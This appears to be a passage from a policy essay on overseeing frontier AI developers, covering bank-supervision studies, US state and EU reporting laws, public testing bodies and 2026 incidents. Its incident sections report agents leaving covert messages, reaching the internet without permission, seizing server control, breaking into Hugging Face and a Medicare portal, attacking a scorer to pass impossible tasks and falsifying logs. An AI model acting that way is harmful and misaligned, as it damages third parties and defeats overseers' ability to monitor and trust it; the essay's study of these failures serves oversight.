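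*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that the two kinds of supervisor gave the same bank. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered banks with assets under $10 billion and ratings of 3 or better from 1996 to 2010, though one of the researchers said the results also held for weaker banks. Each bank was examined on a fixed schedule, every 12 or 18 months, so it could not arrange for the more lenient supervisor to come in a bad year.

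Agarwal and colleagues reported in the 2012 version of the study that federal supervisors lowered ratings about twice as often as state supervisors. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits when a federal supervisor was in charge. The banks were probably admitting to problems they had not reported to the state, since a change of supervisor was unlikely to make borrowers stop paying. If so, what a regulator learns from a firm's reports depends partly on how strict the firm expects that regulator to be.

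A tougher rating is not necessarily more accurate, but later events suggest that state supervisors were often too lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found more bank failures in states whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones. In a 2013 version, they also found that leniency towards a bank predicted severe trouble there.

In the 2012 version, the researchers attributed some of the leniency to capture and to differences in staff. By the 2013 version, they found no support for corruption, including leniency by supervisors hoping for industry jobs. They pointed instead to state supervisors' smaller resources and greater concern for the local economy. A supervisor who spares a weak bank to protect local borrowers may be acting in good faith, but the bank still benefits.

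This is strong evidence that officials can apply the same rules differently. It doesn't show that a formula would do better, since both supervisors used judgement. When German supervisors relied on a formula, it used the banks' own estimates of risk, which were too low.

### Where the findings apply

The audit reform worked because two people could measure the same chimney a few days apart and expect similar results. Without an agreed way to measure pollution, officials could still assign auditors and pay them from a central fund, but they could not easily reward accuracy or prove a report false. This is a problem for proposals that AI developers pay their evaluators through a common fund, because tests of dangerous abilities are much less settled than tests of waste water.

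The reform also needed enough auditors who could replace one another. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms, and an auditor could complete a visit to a textile plant in one day. Duflo and colleagues note that assignments of more than a year may be better when auditors need a long time to understand a client. Longer assignments would let auditors learn more but would also give them more time to become close to the client.

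The gain from letting officials choose which plants to inspect depends on having far more firms than inspectors. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator could examine all of them. It would still have to choose which models and records to look at, and poor information could lead it to the wrong ones.

Kang and Silveira's results depend on frequent violations that plants report and boards can count. They used 15,827 violations to estimate how penalties vary. A regulator worried about one rare disaster has no such record, so it cannot learn from past penalties how large the next penalty needs to be.

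The evidence that auditors respond to whoever chooses and pays them probably applies more widely, since the same firms changed their reports when the incentives changed. Bank examiners disagreed even though they had a common rating scale, long experience and thousands of banks to compare. Officials judging a new technology without an agreed scale would probably disagree more, and with only a few firms to examine, it would be harder to find out who was right.

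## Reporting and disclosure laws for frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

When governments began to consider rules for frontier AI, officials had no agreed scale for its risks and only a few firms to compare, so the first proposals focused on getting information from developers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) called for a process to set safety standards, registration and reporting to show regulators how companies were building their models, and a way to enforce the standards. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. It considered giving an authority the power to punish breaches, or requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model and perhaps before training one.

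Officials need far more knowledge to license models than to collect reports, because they need a reason to think a model is dangerous before refusing it a licence. Anderljung and colleagues warned that dangerous abilities can appear without anyone predicting or noticing them. They wanted the rules to cover models that might have such abilities, because many precautions have to be taken before anyone knows whether a model has them. They conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a regulation, and suggested starting with models trained using a very large amount of computation.

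The United States began with reporting requirements, which President Biden imposed in an October 2023 executive order under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Companies had to tell the Department of Commerce about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order set no limit on how dangerous a model could be. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

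Kolt and colleagues (2024) wanted developers to report to one another and to independent experts as well as to governments. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommended starting with broad principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, and replacing them with specific rules as knowledge improved. This avoids writing detailed rules too early, but until the specific rules exist, someone has to decide what "safe and secure" means for each model. The paper therefore also urged governments to supervise developers closely and to build up their own expertise quickly.

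In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created something like a commission, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and refrain from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the threshold and the requirements for auditors. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

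Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan also thought that training compute was a poor way to identify dangerous models. In their 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, they proposed regulating companies instead, selected for example by their annual spending on AI research. They argued that much of the risk comes from a company's overall conduct, including how well it guards its weights and research secrets and how its staff use systems that the public never sees. A law aimed at the company would cover that conduct even when no single model crossed a threshold, and it would exempt small start-ups.

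Regulating companies rather than models would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. It also requires different expertise. An official no longer has to decide which models count, but must judge whether the company manages its risks well, which the inspectors of Piper Alpha failed to do.

### Three state laws

California's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the board, the yearly audit and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

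AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) places some duties on every frontier developer and further duties on large ones. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, including details such as the model's intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. A large frontier developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments in the release report and send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping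 its developer's control.

The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly plans for disasters such as fires and earthquakes. SB 53 gives the office no power to demand test data or inspect a company. It may write regulations about which federal reporting rules can replace the state's, but not about what a framework must contain.

An earlier text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which CounselStack reproduces, required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. It also prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version has neither requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

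Most of the final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's wording, with some important changes. California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. California also lets developers set their own reasonable schedule for reporting on internal use, while in New York the state has to agree to the schedule.

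New York also created an office to apply the law within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The large developers pay its running costs. It can write regulations and consider further reporting duties, for instance about what happened after an incident. Although the office is run by a single superintendent rather than a commission, it has a budget and the power to change what companies must report. The early railroad commissions needed both. The office's ability to understand what companies report will depend on whom it hires.

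Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It takes effect in January 2027, though the duty to publish a framework starts a year later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits.

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the duties on frameworks and disclosure. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but it can require auditors to read those documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old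 system.

The state may learn less from the audit than the auditor does. The developer publishes the report with redactions to protect matters such as trade secrets and security, and the law also gives officials who request access the report "with redactions". An official who suspects that a redacted paragraph describes a failure would have to find another way to read it.

### The European rules

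The European Union's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. All providers must publish a summary of the content used for training. They must also keep technical documents that the authorities can request, unless the model is free, open-source and poses no systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

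A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the EU AI Act's requirements, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Signatories write a safety framework and, before releasing a model, give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on the model's abilities and risks. These reports give European officials far more technical detail about a released model than American states get from the summaries they receive.

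The Code still leaves many important judgements to the companies. Kwon and Casper note that signatories define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. A signatory must reassess a model when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its earlier case for safety. A company that adds tools and training in small steps may never conclude that this has happened.

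| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same two tests as California | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
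| What they publish | Framework and release reports | Framework and release reports | Framework, release reports and redacted audit | Summary of training content; under the Code, shortened safety documents where needed |
| What only officials receive | Incident reports and summaries on internal use | The same, plus contact details from registration | Incident reports and summaries on internal use | Technical documents on request, full safety documents and incident reports |
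| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Who checks | Emergency office reviews incidents; Attorney General can sue | New office reviews reports; Attorney General can sue | Auditor hired by the developer; Attorney General can sue | AI Office, which can test models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

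All three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* is the source for the Illinois penalties.

### What officials need to know to detect a breach

An official can easily detect a missing framework by looking at the company's website. A missing release report is nearly as easy to detect when the model is new. When a company updates an existing model, the official must decide whether the company has "substantially modified" it, and the state laws let each developer describe in its framework how it makes that decision.

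It is harder to tell whether a company follows its framework, and how much harder depends on how precisely the company wrote it. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that scores above 50 per cent on a named test of biological knowledge, and another promises safeguards "appropriate to the risk". An official could use a single score sheet to prove that the first developer broke its promise. To prove that the second did, the official would have to establish what the risk was and which safeguards would have been appropriate. The laws punish developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives developers a reason to write vague ones.

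A developer can also change the commitments in its framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification, so it could relax a commitment, release a model the same day and explain the change weeks later. Critics could still compare the two versions, but the model would already be in use.

California and New York ask companies for a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The states do not collect the test results behind the summary, so officials can check whether it arrived on time but not whether it is fair. A company that carries out few assessments also has little to summarise. Its framework has to describe how it assesses this risk, but the company decides how often to do so.

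With incident reports, officials first need to learn that an incident happened. Members of the public can report incidents too, but an accident inside a company may leave no trace outside it. The state definitions are also narrow. The theft of a model's weights would not count as a critical safety incident in any of the three states if nobody was hurt. A break-in by a model into another company's computers would probably not count either, unless it caused injury or catastrophic damage, or the model had deceived its own developer in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. The European Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when the company has never released the model.

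California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could delay its report by being slow to decide what it has found. New York closes this gap by also starting its 72-hour deadline period when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Illinois uses the same test. To prove that a report was late, officials would need internal messages showing who knew what, and when. They would also need to understand the facts well enough to say what a reasonable developer would have concluded from them.

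All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Suppose a developer states that its model cannot help a novice make a weapon, and is wrong. If the company had hidden a test result that suggested otherwise, this would be strong evidence of a breach. If its tests had missed the ability and nobody knew of a better test, there would probably be no breach. The ban therefore discourages developers from hiding risks they know about, but can do little about risks that nobody knows how to detect.

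Employees may be the best source of evidence for most of these breaches. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report. If a worker shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Illinois also protects employees, but the RAISE Act contains no such protections.

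### Finding out who is covered

An authority normally establishes that a law covers a company, demands its records, checks whether it has complied and then enforces the law. Kwon and Casper argue that this sequence breaks down for models that a company keeps internal, because the authority may need the records to establish that the law covers the company.

Suppose a company with $700 million in revenue says that its largest model took 0.9 × 10^26 operations to train, which is below the threshold. It then spends six months training the model further to write software for its own engineers, and never sells access to it. California counts later training, so the company becomes a large frontier developer if the extra training takes more than 0.1 × 10^26 operations. From then on, it should publish a framework and send summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state.

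If the state receives no report, the company may have stayed below the threshold and owed none, or it may have crossed the threshold and broken the law. Officials can look up or estimate the company's revenue, but the amount of computation is in the company's own records. If the model were on sale, customers and rival developers could test it and judge whether it seemed too capable for the computation the company claimed, but outsiders cannot test an internal model.

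A state attorney general investigating a suspected violation can usually subpoena records without first proving that the law covers the company. But the attorney general needs a reason to suspect a violation, and that would most likely come from an employee. The engineer who runs the computing cluster would know how much computing power was used in training, but SB 53's specific whistleblower protections may not cover that engineer, whose job is not to manage safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law would still apply.

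New York deals with part of this by requiring companies to identify themselves. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The statement gives the company's names, offices, main owners and three contacts, one of whom must take questions from the authorities. The office publishes a list of registered companies. Illinois will require a similar statement every year.

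Under a registration requirement, a company can no longer wait for officials to work out that the law applies to it, because failing to register is itself a violation. The list is also public, so an employee, investor or competitor who knows how large the company's models are can see that its name is missing and report it to officials, who then know what to ask about.

It is less effective against a company that deliberately stays silent. In the example, New York would still need the computation records to show that the company should have registered. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, 0.07 per cent of the lowest revenue at which the duty applies. The company would also risk larger penalties for not publishing a framework, but only if someone could show that it was above the threshold. If it kept its model and engineers out of New York, the state's law would not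 apply.

The statement also does not have to list any models. Officials will know that a company is a large frontier developer, but not how many unreleased systems it runs, what those systems can do or what they have access to. Kwon and Casper regard this as the main gap in registration. New York could partly fix it without a new law, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The office could ask each company for a list of its frontier models, the computation used for each and whether its staff use them. The answers would still come from the company, but a false answer would itself be a violation.

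The revenue test leaves another gap. Suppose investors give a new laboratory $5 billion, and it trains a model above the threshold without selling anything. It is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it does not have to provide a framework or summaries on internal use, or to register. It has to report critical safety incidents, but the main penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large frontier developers. A test based on research spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, would have covered this laboratory from the start.

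Biden's order had also required the owners of large computing clusters to report them. Officials could have compared those reports with the list of companies reporting large training runs and asked what the remaining clusters were for. None of the three state laws has an equivalent requirement.

The European Union is in a better position with models on the market. A provider must notify the AI Office when a model meets the test for systemic risk, as EUbusiness explains, so here too the first step depends on the company. But the Commission can request information from any provider of a general-purpose model, including one that says it used fewer than 10^25 operations to train its model. Most of these providers must keep technical documents that include the amount of computation used in training, so the Commission can ask for the figure that determines whether the heavier duties apply.

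The Act less clearly covers a model that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper think it usually does once the company builds the model into a working system for its own use in Europe, though nobody has tested this reading. Even if they are right, the Code requires the detailed report only when a company puts a model on the market, so for an internal model officials would mainly see the general framework and any reports of serious incidents. A US federal bill introduced in 2025 would let officials demand code and weights, but they would first have to know which companies to ask.

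### Enforcement so far

The European Union's duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office handles these models directly. Recent amendments delayed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or later, but not these enforcement powers.

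The AI Office may begin with what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the company. The European Commission can then send a formal request under *Article 91* of the Act, stating its legal basis, its purpose, the information it needs and a deadline. A company that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine for that alone. American railroads could ignore similar demands from regulators until the Hepburn Act of 1906 let courts enforce them.

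If documents are not enough, the Commission can examine the model. A 2026 regulation (EUR-Lex) sets out how it gets access and how it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. This power is the clearest difference from the state laws, because it lets officials produce their own evidence. But the EPA caught few cheats by repeating the carmakers' standard test, so much will depend on whether the experts can devise tests that the developer has not already run.

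At the end of the process, the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if a company offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can also settle the matter by making them legally binding, much as it does in competition cases. Settling is quicker than a long dispute and draws on the company's knowledge of its model. But to accept an offer sensibly, officials have to judge whether it would reduce the risk, and the company will usually know more about that than they do.

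The size of the fines gives companies a reason to cooperate. A company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined up to €600 million. In California, a company of similar size could be fined up to $1 million per violation, or 0.005 per cent of $20 billion, although a court might count several violations in one case.

Just before the powers took effect, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the AI Office was expected to begin with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security. This is a sensible start for an inexperienced regulator, because it can ask several companies the same questions and compare their answers. The Massachusetts railroad commissioners had found their companies' returns of little use until every line kept its accounts the same way. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that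 were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, so some comparisons will have to wait.

Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue a developer for a penalty, though others can complain if they believe it has broken the law. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, and the two sides disagreed about what the framework's wording meant.

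The group needed no special access to make its case, because it could compare the framework and the model report that OpenAI had published. To decide who was right, though, an official would have to interpret a document that the company had written and could rewrite. If the answer depended on what the model could do, the official would also need test results that SB 53 does not require the company to hand over.

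## What governments and outside evaluators could see in 2026

A government that can test models itself doesn't have to rely on developers' reports. In 2026 Britain had the best-funded public testers, and the European Union had the strongest legal powers. The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had little funding for public testing and little legal power over developers.

### Three public bodies

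Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the government's technology department. AISI reports that it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority use of more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. The department's spending plan, DSIT (2025), allots it slightly less from 2026, £60 million a year until 2030 (£240 million in total). Many of the technical staff took a pay cut to join, according to a column in Mint. This is an achievement, since Britain's offshore inspectorate struggled to compete for specialists in the 1980s, but it also means that AISI depends on people willing to earn less.

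The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan. AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. CAISI's small team is well regarded and includes Paul Christiano, who formerly led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But no statute sets out CAISI's duties, and neither developers nor other parts of the government have to act on its findings.

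CAISI is also exposed to politics. In April the White House removed its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

Unlike the other two, the EU's AI Office can require companies to give it access to a model. But its powers took effect 20 days after the year's best-known incident ended, and it still sees little of the models that companies haven't released.

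System cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks, give the clearest public evidence of what AISI adds. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The developers had also tested these models, so AISI apparently found weaknesses they had missed. The comparison with CAISI is less reliable, because each developer decides what to put on its card and may have left out CAISI's findings.

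AISI sees unreleased models because developers let it. It has no enforcement powers, and a company that disliked its findings could stop sharing models. Its staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders learn little of what they see unless AISI or the developer publishes it. Relying on consent probably also affects which models AISI sees, because an agreement to test models before release gives a developer no obvious occasion to share one it never plans to release. A model of this kind was behind most of the attack on Hugging Face in July.

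### How long the incidents stayed hidden

During tests in 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. The targets included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

The Hugging Face dates below come from a technical report by OpenAI, and the dates for Anthropic's models come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Most of the Medicare dates come from government emails that the Australian parliament released. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets these out in order. A government's date marked "at the latest" is the day the company told the public.

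| Incident | When it happened | Developer knew | Government knew | Public knew | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 21 July at the latest | 16 July (the break-in), 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face found the break-in; OpenAI then traced it to its own agents |
| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | 19 June | 12 August at the latest | 10 September (email), 19 September (prime minister's office) | Late September | OpenAI, going back over old runs |
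| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July at the latest | 30 July | Anthropic, going back over old tests |

The delays vary a good deal.

| Incident | From the event to the developer's discovery | From discovery to telling those affected | From discovery to telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 29 days | About 6 weeks |
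| Anthropic's earliest incident | 12 to 16 weeks | 3 days | 6 days |

Some OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier than the company's nine days would suggest. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. In May, agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) began leaving messages for one another on an internal server. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team noticed both behaviours.

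On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took the server offline and added new restrictions, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the agents' messages. The company had most of the information, but nobody had put it together. The FAA had similarly received its information about the 737 MAX in fragments.

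OpenAI then needed the victim's help to work out what its agents had done. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data were safe. On 19 July, an alert about other activity led OpenAI's investigators to a store of files containing Hugging Face login credentials. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

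The Medicare agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test when the portal refused some of its requests. It got around the restriction and read internal files. OpenAI and the Australian government both say there is no evidence that it saw patients' records. OpenAI found the episode in a review of billions of past runs, prompted partly by the Hugging Face attack, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*.

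OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The company said it spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent its email at 2.42 am to a mailbox for public reports of security flaws, and nobody at the agency dealt with it until the following afternoon. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September, nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month while attending the United Nations General Assembly in New York.

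Anthropic started checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It searched 141,006 runs for signs that a model had reached the internet and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment. In the most serious case, a model got into a real company's database and continued its attack after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

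### Why a reporting deadline would have changed little

If Australia had required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach within 15 days of discovering it, as California does for critical safety incidents, the report would have been due on 27 August, 69 days after the breach. The government actually found out after 83 days. A 72-hour deadline, like New York's, would have reduced the delay to 57 days. Even an immediate report would have come after 54 days, because OpenAI didn't know about the breach until then.

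A reporting deadline would have helped even less in Anthropic's case. The company contacted the victims three days after finding the incidents and told the public three days later, well within California's 15-day limit. But by then the earliest break-in was about three months old. New York's deadline also starts when a developer learns facts that should make it suspect an incident, but that doesn't help if those facts are in records nobody has read.

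The delays ended when someone had a reason to look. Hugging Face noticed an intruder and said so publicly. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and announced this, which led Anthropic to search its records. OpenAI's wider search also found the Medicare breach. Anthropic's search took two days, and the company could have done it at any time. A law might therefore do more good by requiring developers to search their test records regularly, for example every two weeks, than by shortening the deadline for reporting what they happen to find.

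Such a rule would be easy to write, but someone would have to decide what the searches should look for. Anthropic looked for models that had reached the internet during tests that were supposed to prevent it. The same search would probably have missed the Medicare breach, because that agent's task was to find information online. An official would need to know about both kinds of failure to write a good instruction, and hardly anyone knew about both in June.

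### What METR and Redwood Research could establish

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on six days at OpenAI's offices, conversations with nine of the company's researchers, and about 1,300 records of agents' runs.

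They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they could get a passing score only by cheating.

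The outsiders also disagreed with OpenAI about the purpose of the attack. OpenAI describes agents that went looking for the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but that the agents' written reasoning shows they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed the main cause of the attack.

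How much the researchers could learn depended on what OpenAI gave them. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger one. To test the larger set, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the set for the run that had produced each one. They concluded that their records covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This is a sensible way to check a firm's disclosure, although OpenAI had also supplied the messages.

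They could not settle some other questions:

- OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, how the behaviour arose, how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far the agents got into its own systems, and whether its planned fixes were adequate.
- The researchers could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away.
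- More than 7 per cent of the records contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The ones the researchers found were small and obvious experiments, but they could not rule out that agents had also altered or deleted records without leaving a trace.

The three researchers also had far too much material to read. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The computing would have cost about $400,000, but OpenAI provided it free. That amount, for six days' work on one incident, is nearly 3 per cent of CAISI's funding for the year. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, warned in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators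 Ability to Govern AI* (2026) that only people who can afford such computing will be able to hold developers to account.

The researchers took no fee, so they avoided the most obvious conflict of interest that the auditors in Gujarat had. But they needed OpenAI's cooperation. The company could remove any non-public information from their report except the terms of the investigation, and it let them quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, although their private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, the cuts removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their findings, and admitting the pressure makes them more credible. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less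 reason to worry about future invitations.

OpenAI has published its own account of how far the agents got into its systems. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped to check key findings, but it was working for OpenAI. In July, before the three researchers started work, METR had called for fuller independent investigations of such incidents, which would trace the behaviour to its causes in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that these investigations could take weeks or months.

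### The June export restriction

The United States government also made a major decision about frontier models with little technical knowledge of its own. In June 2026 it placed export controls, which limit what a company may supply to foreigners, on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable.

CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days before it went offline, and CAISI's head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer concludes that this work had little influence on the outcome. Although the Commerce Department formally made the decision, it came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

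Similar bargaining shaped how the restriction ended. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic, but Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on reopening access. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it, with CAISI again only marginally involved. Much of this account comes from unnamed sources in an article that argues for a stronger CAISI. But others complained too. In early July, Whitford (2026) reported in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* that technology companies and policy groups were worried about the government's lack of transparency. She expected the worry to persist because civilian and intelligence agencies did not seem to be coordinating their work.

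The restriction may have been justified, but outsiders cannot easily tell because CAISI could not publish its assessments. More testing would not necessarily have led to a better decision, since no law specified what result would justify blocking a model or required anyone to consult the testers. AISI cannot give orders either, but its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, so its findings have a more direct route to decision-makers.

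### Withheld facts, unobserved conduct and shared ignorance

The Australian prime minister's office learned of the Medicare breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 54 days, then knew for 29 days before telling the Australian government. The news took another 9 days to reach the prime minister's office. A reporting duty can force a developer to disclose only what it knows, so it could have shortened only the 29-day delay. OpenAI also withheld details of the internal model's training, which it cut from the METR and Redwood report. The US government withheld CAISI's assessments from the public.

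Most of the failures before the Hugging Face attack were conduct that no outsider observed. OpenAI's staff let a test continue on 27 June, and the company restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of a server. No regulator could question either decision. Anthropic and Irregular both failed to make sure that their test machines were offline. An inspector with little knowledge of AI could have asked them to demonstrate that the machines were offline, but no one had that job. Such failures are part of the case for placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

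The longest delays occurred when neither developers nor regulators knew the facts. Some facts were easy to find, because the companies' records already contained evidence of the Medicare breach and Anthropic's incidents, and someone only had to look. It is harder to find out why the agents behaved as they did and whether they would do so again. OpenAI reports that, in a later test, a model's tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings used in ChatGPT. But a model can behave differently when tested, so neither developers nor regulators can be sure that the figure holds in ordinary use.

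## The dispute over an AI commission, paid auditors and fixed triggers, June to December 2026

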